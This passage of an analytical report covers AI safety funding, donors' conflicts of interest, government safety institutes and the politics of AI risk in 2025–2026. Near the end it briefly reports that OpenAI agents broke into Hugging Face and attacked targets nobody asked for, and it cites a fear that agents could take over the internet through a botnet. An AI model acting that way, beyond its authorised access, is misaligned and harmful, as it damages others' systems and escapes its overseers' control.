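| Smaller funders | about $32 million | about $63 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1,790 million | about $1,850 million |

The two totals for 2026 are close only by coincidence. Between July and November, the forecast for Longview fell by $150 million, while new entries and higher forecasts for other funders added about $209 million.

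Several of these numbers are guesses. In July the survey's compiler estimated Longview's total for the year by doubling the increase in a running total on its website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November figure is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million is an estimate based on two statements made in June by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience" and planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. By 1 November it had not published a list of the resilience grants. The resilience programme also covers biological threats, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people, so the amount that counts as AI safety depends on the definition.

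Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling on all its giving, including animal welfare. According to the July forecast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, but its main round alone recommended $63 million.

Coefficient's expected billion dollars consists of commitments, which are promises to pay, and grantees may spend the money over several years. Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. By the autumn, the two Coefficient funds that Manifund counts had listed about $287 million in public grants for 2026. That total excluded the grant to Resolution, so outsiders could trace less than a third of the billion through the public database.

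Some money also appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, and BlueDot's own grants, about $11 million in 2026, are listed separately. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund passed about $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and both are on the list. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new system for several donors to decide on grants together. These overlaps come to $16 million at most, less than 1 per cent of the total, so double counting matters much less than the guesses about Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Without those guesses, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.4 billion.

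Adding up grantees' announcements as well would make double counting a bigger problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters, and all three also report their own giving. Resolution will pass on part of its grant, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, so that money could also be counted twice.

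The totals leave out governments and private investors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a return. The totals also leave out gifts in kind, such as the computing that the chip maker Nvidia has promised to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia values this contribution at $250 million over five years.

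### Few new donors

The July survey found that AI's prominence had not yet brought much money from people newly worried about it. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been giving for years and were now giving more.

This had changed a little by November. Astralis said it had drawn on well over a dozen donors in several countries, and the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who had been funding the field through a foundation since 2023, had committed €50 million over three to seven years. Together, Astralis and Beckers account for about 6 per cent of the November total. Promised money does not always arrive. The Navigation Fund, a foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had followed through, and the plan is no longer on its website.

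Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and should supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Most of that apparent diversification comes from the estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, without which Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 71 per cent. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, has also started paying into other people's funds. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, which Tallinn would previously have paid for alone. Applicants whom Coefficient rejects can still apply to that fund, where different people will judge their proposals, but nearly half of the money behind it now comes from Moskovitz too.

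### Safety budgets and share prices

Promises about AI can increase safety budgets by making donors more worried or by making them richer. Coefficient's own explanation is mostly about worry. It cites rapid technical progress, the unprecedented growth of frontier labs' revenue, and the fact that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. There is also evidence that wealth matters. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports that Coefficient renewed its support for global health partly because Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had more assets available. The money for AI safety comes from the same source. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate their giving" and that the AI boom seemed likely to bring a surge of new philanthropy. Worry and wealth have risen together, so we cannot tell from grant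 totals which has mattered more.

The large donors have different financial ties to AI. Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook, whose parent company Meta is now one of the biggest spenders on AI, and he has also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. The OpenAI Foundation is the most exposed, with a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

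These holdings create a conflict of interest as well as a financial risk. A donor's grantees may recommend a strict AI law that might lower the value of the donor's shares. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is for Coefficient to have no financial interest in companies affected by the policies its grants support. The rule covers Coefficient's and Good Ventures' investments, but not necessarily shares that a donor owns personally. It also makes the foundation's funding depend slightly on the price of AI shares. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

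Donors who own AI shares sometimes support restrictions on the industry. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and all of these could cost Anthropic money.

Much more philanthropic money may become available. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would have combined philanthropic assets of $370 billion if both companies went public. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion annually. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave the money away faster. By the same arithmetic, annual giving would be about $9 billion if valuations halved and donors gave 5 per cent.

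Anthropic's share price fell steeply soon after its listing, and OpenAI's unlisted shares are harder to turn into grants. No one knows how much of the money would go to AI safety either. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" what to expect from Anthropic's donors, because they are many separate individuals.

TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that a crash would shrink its funding just as the need for it grew. The first claim is a reasonable worry about future funding, although most current grants still come from the Facebook fortune. The second depends on why valuations fall. There is less danger to study if investors sell because AI has stopped improving, but if they sell because companies have borrowed too much or built too many data centres, the models will be as capable as before and researchers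 will have less money to examine them.

An AI crash would also affect funding differently from the collapse of FTX. The Future Fund lost everything at once because it depended on one company, whose founder was later convicted of fraud. Foundations with large endowments can keep giving through a bad year. The $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend is less than 1 per cent of its stake, and would still be only about 1.5 per cent if the stake lost half its value. But when FTX failed, the other donors' money was in different businesses, whereas an AI crash could hit Good Ventures, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's employees in the same month.

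Grantees are expanding in the hope of more money. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the expected wave of donations well. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and FAR.AI planned in January 2026 to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Building a good research group takes time, so expanding early is sensible if the money comes. If it does not, these organisations will have staff they cannot pay, and safety researchers will have made the same mistake as other people who spend money based on a promise about AI.

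### A dollar for safety, $400 for data centres

*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Tom's Hardware* puts the four companies' combined spending in 2025 at about $410 billion.

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding for AI safety | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
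| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | $740 billion |
| Safety funding as a share of capital spending | 0.14% | 0.25% |

On these figures, donors will provide about $1 for every $400 that the four companies invest. The share has risen because safety funding roughly tripled while capital spending grew by 80 per cent. Without Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, it would still rise, from 0.12 per cent in 2025 to 0.19 per cent in 2026. So over these two years, philanthropic funding, at least, did not fit the prediction that safety's share falls as expectations rise. But much of the increase depends on one foundation's decision, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

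The two sums measure different things, so their ratio is not the share of AI spending that goes to safety. Capital spending buys buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years and bring in income, and some of it, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, is unrelated to AI. Grants mostly pay for salaries and computing. The four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the safety figure leaves out government funding and the labs' own safety researchers. Some grant money also goes to the four companies, when safety researchers rent computers from them.

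There is no reason for safety research to cost a fixed fraction of a data centre, because a second identical data centre doubles the bill without creating a new scientific problem. The ratio of philanthropic safety funding to the four companies' planned capital spending is more useful for showing how much safety funding could grow. If the companies matched the entire philanthropic total, their planned capital spending would rise by a quarter of one per cent.

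### What the companies spend themselves

One estimate for 2023 put the cost of safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). The figure comes from multiplying a guess at the number of safety researchers by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover office space, computing and other costs. The guess for Anthropic was between 10 and 40 people. The estimate was probably too low even then, because the doubling was based on non-profits, whose researchers use far less computing than those at large labs.

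That estimate is now useless as a guide to current spending, since it put Anthropic's staff at 164 and the company has more than 5,000 employees today. The labs publish test results and, in Anthropic's case, risk reports, but no comparable annual total for safety research seems to be public. An outsider can add up philanthropic grants, with the problems described above, but cannot tell whether the labs spend less on safety than donors do or several times as much.

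The companies disclose some of the money they give to outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund appears to be winding down and announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September, but it excludes small start-ups that sell such data. These are tiny amounts for companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions on equipment.

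### Do funders choose the questions?

A few funders can influence both the size of a young field and what it studies. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper looks at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

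Donors pay for both the AI safety community's recruiting and its research, which support each other. Ahmed and colleagues begin by imagining a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and the community's forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings on papers that the same forums recommend, with each step making the next more natural. They find that the FTX Future Fund's grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI, and they note that the community survived the fund's collapse.

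Campos and Schiff describe how funding helped some ideas about AI safety more than others. The earliest researchers thought controlling a superintelligent machine would be extremely hard and that AI might improve very suddenly. From about 2015, a new group close to the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy thought the technical problem was more manageable and expected gradual progress. People who believe this have good reason to run experiments on existing models and cooperate with AI companies. Open Philanthropy's grants, in Campos and Schiff's words, let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", from student fellowships to whole new organisations.

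Critics also say that friendships and professional ties between funders and AI companies may make it harder to fund work the companies would regard as hostile. The most disputed case is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped speed up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Neither side can show what would have happened without the grant.

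Several facts weigh against the charge that funders decide what the field believes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries. The foundation gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament the foundation had not specifically funded. This is evidence of openness, though the funder still chose the subject. Funders' preferences also change. Resolution plans to work on alignment theory as well as experiments, so Coefficient's largest AI safety grant does not go only to the kind of work the newer group originally preferred.

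Ahmed and colleagues' study can show how ideas spread through forums, prizes and jobs, but not what researchers would have studied if somebody else had paid. It also does not show that the AI safety community is wrong about AI. Most scientific fields train their own successors and judge their own papers, and it matters more whether anyone outside the community checks the results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, these researchers avoided the drawbacks of universities but may also have lost some of the strengths.

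*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie was the only assessor, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, the pilot suggests that alignment researchers are more willing to admit doubt than to pay outsiders to test their claims. Navaie proposes a code of research practice, including independent verification, that journals, funders and labs could apply.

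The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows how hard it can be to bring in other opinions. After disputes over the fund's process, the company that runs it admitted that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. The company has invited nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The four it has named include FAR.AI, a grantee of the fund.

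## Governments and AI safety, from the Bletchley summit to the White House accord

Donors can fund safety research, but only a government can force a company to give researchers access. British and American leaders took up AI safety in 2023 and spoke openly of catastrophe, but by early 2025 they were talking mostly about growth and national strength. On a single day in September 2026, the Trump administration backed a rapid expansion of data centres and announced safety audits. Over this whole period, budgets and laws changed much less than leaders' speeches did.

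### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. They wanted it to make these systems safe and to help Britain build and use them. The taskforce soon concentrated on safety under its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

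The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks and meet again, but not to adopt any rules. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither institute had legal power to demand access to a model, so they could test only what companies agreed to show them.

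President Biden signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI two days before the Bletchley summit. The order applied mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. But it also required developers of very large models to report the results of their safety tests, under a defence law from the Korean War. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

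President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The following month, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission had expressed a similar fear about nuclear power in 1955. Vance also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company, and safety researchers should take that argument seriously.

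The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Vance objected to regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and emphasized economic development and wider access to the technology. The United States and China both endorsed its voluntary declaration. The move away from safety in the summits' titles may partly reflect the change of hosts, as well as declining government interest in safety. France wanted investment and India wanted to speak for poorer countries, and either might have chosen the same theme had it hosted in 2023.

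### New names and old budgets

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change, although the government added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

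If the new names had marked a retreat from safety, the budgets should have fallen. They did not.

| | Before the new name | After the new name |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | £100 million to start with, announced in 2023 | about £66 million a year (2025) |
| American institute, approved by Congress | up to $10 million (2024) | up to $10 million (2026) |
| American institute, requested by the president | – | $28 million (2027) |

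The British figures are not strictly comparable because the first £100 million was start-up money rather than an annual budget. Spread evenly over the two financial years to March 2025, it comes to £50 million a year, so funding did not obviously fall after the name change. The American figure for 2026 comes from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The request comes from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), which puts CAISI's current budget slightly higher, at $11 million.

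The request for 2027 stands out because the president wanted to shrink the rest of NIST. Excluding local projects added by members of Congress, the agency's budget would fall by 28 per cent, from $1,183.9 million to $854 million, while CAISI's share of it would rise from about 0.9 to 3.3 per cent. But Congress sets the final budget, and in November it still had not done so. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

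It is also unclear how much of the $28 million would pay for safety. Gates and Szakal list testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats among the money's purposes, but they also list faster innovation and America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Loss of human control is not on the list. If three-fifths of the $28 million went to promoting adoption, $11.2 million would remain for testing, about the same as CAISI's entire current budget.

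CAISI therefore has a dual mandate similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, though it cannot license anything. Britain's taskforce was meant to both promote AI and make it safe, then narrowed to safety, while the American institute began with safety and later took on promotion.

Some members of Congress think CAISI has far too little money. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give it a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the job would cost. If each expert cost a hypothetical $400,000 a year, $20 million would pay for 50. The bill would also rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

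The United States government still spends much less on its main AI testing body than the $160 million that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, granted to a single research organisation, Resolution. Even $100 million would be less than that grant.

### How safety testing returned to the White House

In July 2025 Trump published an AI Action Plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. It came with executive orders to speed up data centres and promote exports of American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. By May 2026 his officials were considering whether the government should test powerful models before companies released them.

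A draft order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the event. On 2 June he signed a weaker version without a ceremony. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the final order cut the review to 30 days. Companies could choose whether to take part. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which combines two aims.

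On 29 September Trump met technology executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them, although they planned to spend a combined $390 billion or so on data centres and other equipment in 2026. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed the rapid building of data centres that day, despite local objections (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

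The accord gave no dates. In early December the companies agreed some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
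| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

Some of these promises are easy to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had kept its pledge of a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI must also have a safety monitoring team in place four months after it disbanded its Preparedness team. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by only signing a contract. The promise about the board is weaker still, because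 it only requires a company to aim to hold a meeting.

### What calling all AI "super" does

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some agencies were still saying "AI" at the time.

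AI developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost everything, but the new usage also covers a program that sorts post. Few promises about technology have gone as far as this one, which describes the promised result as something the country already has.

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" has had little legal effect so far. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged, though Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order may do more harm in public debate, because people who warn about machines far more capable than humans can no longer rely on the usual word for them. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban only superintelligence, but a voter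 who has picked up the government's vocabulary could easily think he wants to ban all AI.

### The bills, and who is bound

House committees passed eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month the Senate had Sanders's ban, a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

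The most serious proposals came at the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
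- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent checkers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic backers, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

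Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait given the speed of AI progress. The act would also give CAISI far more work than it can do on $10 million a year. If Congress assigns these duties without the money to carry them out, CAISI could end up like the Atomic Energy Commission, whose caseload far outgrew its staff in the late 1960s.

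Most of what American leaders have announced since 2023 does not bind AI companies.

| Measure | Who must obey it |
|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule for very large models (2023) | Developers, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Nobody |
| Trump's order on reviewing models (June 2026) | Federal agencies; companies can choose to take part |
| Order on the term "super intelligence" (September 2026) | Federal agencies |
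| White House accord and its deadlines | Nobody |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Nobody unless Congress passes them |
| European Union's AI Act | Companies that offer AI systems in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Large developers, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |

Some of these arrangements may not be entirely voluntary. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company that sells to the government, or fears what the government could do to it, may not feel free to refuse, especially after the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But this pressure depends on who is in office. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

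### What researchers learn from official documents

Researchers have studied how governments talk about AI mainly by reading what they publish. In a 2022 article, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. They looked for sociotechnical imaginaries, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology will bring about.

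The four governments all said that AI is inevitable, that it will transform society, and that its uncertain future calls for national leadership. The futures they described differed with each country's politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments then lock themselves into these visions, because spending money on a vision creates pressure to make it come true. Their argument is close to van Lente's account of how promises become requirements, applied to states. The four governments wrote their strategies before ChatGPT was released, so the comparison cannot explain events after Bletchley, but it shows that the language of inevitability and national competition is older than the present boom.

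In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine accounts of AI's risks through one text from each of three camps. The first is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction. The second is the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the third is a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The researchers ask the same questions of each text: what future it describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and how much people can still change.

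They found that each of the three camps treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its own remedy, whether that is a global halt, free markets or community resistance. They argue that such stories narrow the choices governments consider, and recommend policies that officials adjust as they see the results.

One text cannot represent a whole camp, and people write manifestos to sound certain, so the choice of texts partly produced the finding. Oldenburg and Papyshev also apply the idea of determinism too broadly to government policy, detecting it in the European Union's fixed risk categories, Biden's use of computing power as a threshold, Trump's talk of a race and Chinese industrial planning. If governments with such different policies all share the assumption, it can't explain why their policies differ. The largest gap, which they acknowledge, is that they do not know how these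 ideas reach policymakers. They suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

They also describe a study by Bakiner (2023) that looks a little more directly at the process. It covers 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and finds that respondents often disagreed with lawmakers about how to regulate AI. A researcher could compare the responses with the final text to see whose wording it includes, but a match would be weak evidence of influence, since lawmakers may already have had the same idea.

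Congress kept the funding ceiling for CAISI, the American institute, at $10 million, and the administration that had removed "safety" from the institute's name later requested nearly three times as much. A reader relying only on what Vance and Lutnick said in 2025 would have wrongly predicted a smaller budget. Budget papers record what a president requested or what Congress allowed, but "up to $10 million" does not show how much CAISI spent, or on what. Statutes are better evidence of what companies must do, but they do not show whether companies comply.

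### Why attention fell and rose again

A change of government best explains the American policy shift in 2025. The Republican party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. AI systems were becoming more capable, so falling risk cannot be the reason. Elections may not explain policy changes elsewhere. In Britain, Labour won in 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but it had not introduced any when it renamed the institute seven months later.

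Promises of growth are consistent with the speeches in Paris, but they do not explain why attention to safety returned in 2026, when officials in Washington were no less hopeful about AI. Trump combined safety audits with data centres and a grander name for the technology, so high expectations evidently did not rule out an interest in safety. They probably affected the form that interest took, since officials who want faster building have good reason to prefer voluntary checks.

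New capabilities and incidents better explain the return. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), published in May, includes a statement from the Future of Life Institute calling Anthropic's Mythos model a "wakeup call" because it could have "wreaked havoc on the internet". The institute campaigns for regulation, so it had a reason to read events this way. But Trump's June order fits its account, because it included a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, the area in which Mythos had caused alarm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September the accord's safety standards included protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. In both cases the remedy matched the latest scare, which would be surprising if officials had been responding only to lobbyists or voters.

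Rivalry with China and lobbying help to explain why the measures were weak. Trump told reporters that he had cancelled the May signing because "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). His statement is the same kind of evidence as the Atomic Energy commissioner's remark in 1956 that waiting for proof of safety might delay an important programme. Craig McDonogh, an outside adviser, told PPC Land that the delay followed objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. McDonogh's account is second-hand. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a lobbyist who wants a shorter review will naturally say that a long one helps China.

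Rivalry can also encourage testing. One reason the administration is requesting more money is that it wants CAISI to examine Chinese models for weaknesses. China was already a rival in 2023, when Sunak invited it to Bletchley, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the mood changed later.

The November 2026 elections may have helped to strengthen the bills. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the vote. The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals appeared within about a month after the vote, in which Democrats won control of Congress from January. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by their own publication in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. But Hawley, Kennedy and Sanders had proposed their bills before the election, and politicians of both parties were already alarmed.

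If incidents and new capabilities drove most of the recovery, official attention could fade again after a quiet year. The six companies could then stop hiring auditors without breaking any federal law.

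## Warnings of catastrophe as a sales pitch: the dispute of 2026

Public attention to the dangers of AI jumped in September 2026 after a researcher explained why he had left Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that he had resigned because neither company was acting responsibly. In one of the posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

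Coxon had reason to expect that accusation. Critics had argued for years that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both made safety part of their appeal to investors.

### From a resignation to a backlash

Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found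 a non-profit, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The posts had 169 million views by 13 September. The blogger paddo (2026) calculated in *I Agree With Jacob* that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received, which implies about 6 million for Leike. By 25 September the count was only 173 million, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who read the posts may be far lower.

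Many Americans were already worried. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI, and 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares this with the same survey's finding that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. After Coxon resigned, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. YouGov asked what people believed, while Blue Rose tracked how much the subject mattered to them. Together, the polls suggest that Coxon made an existing fear more pressing, but they do not show that he persuaded many new people.

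The rise in attention surprised some campaigners. Less than a year earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had tested messages on 1,063 people and argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction does not mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They recommended talking about jobs and mental health. Their argument was about sustained political action, so a few weeks of alarm do not refute it.

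Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The essay calls for companies to improve their models more slowly, and gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

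Amodei's plan has three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies could keep training models in the meantime. Amodei thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal.

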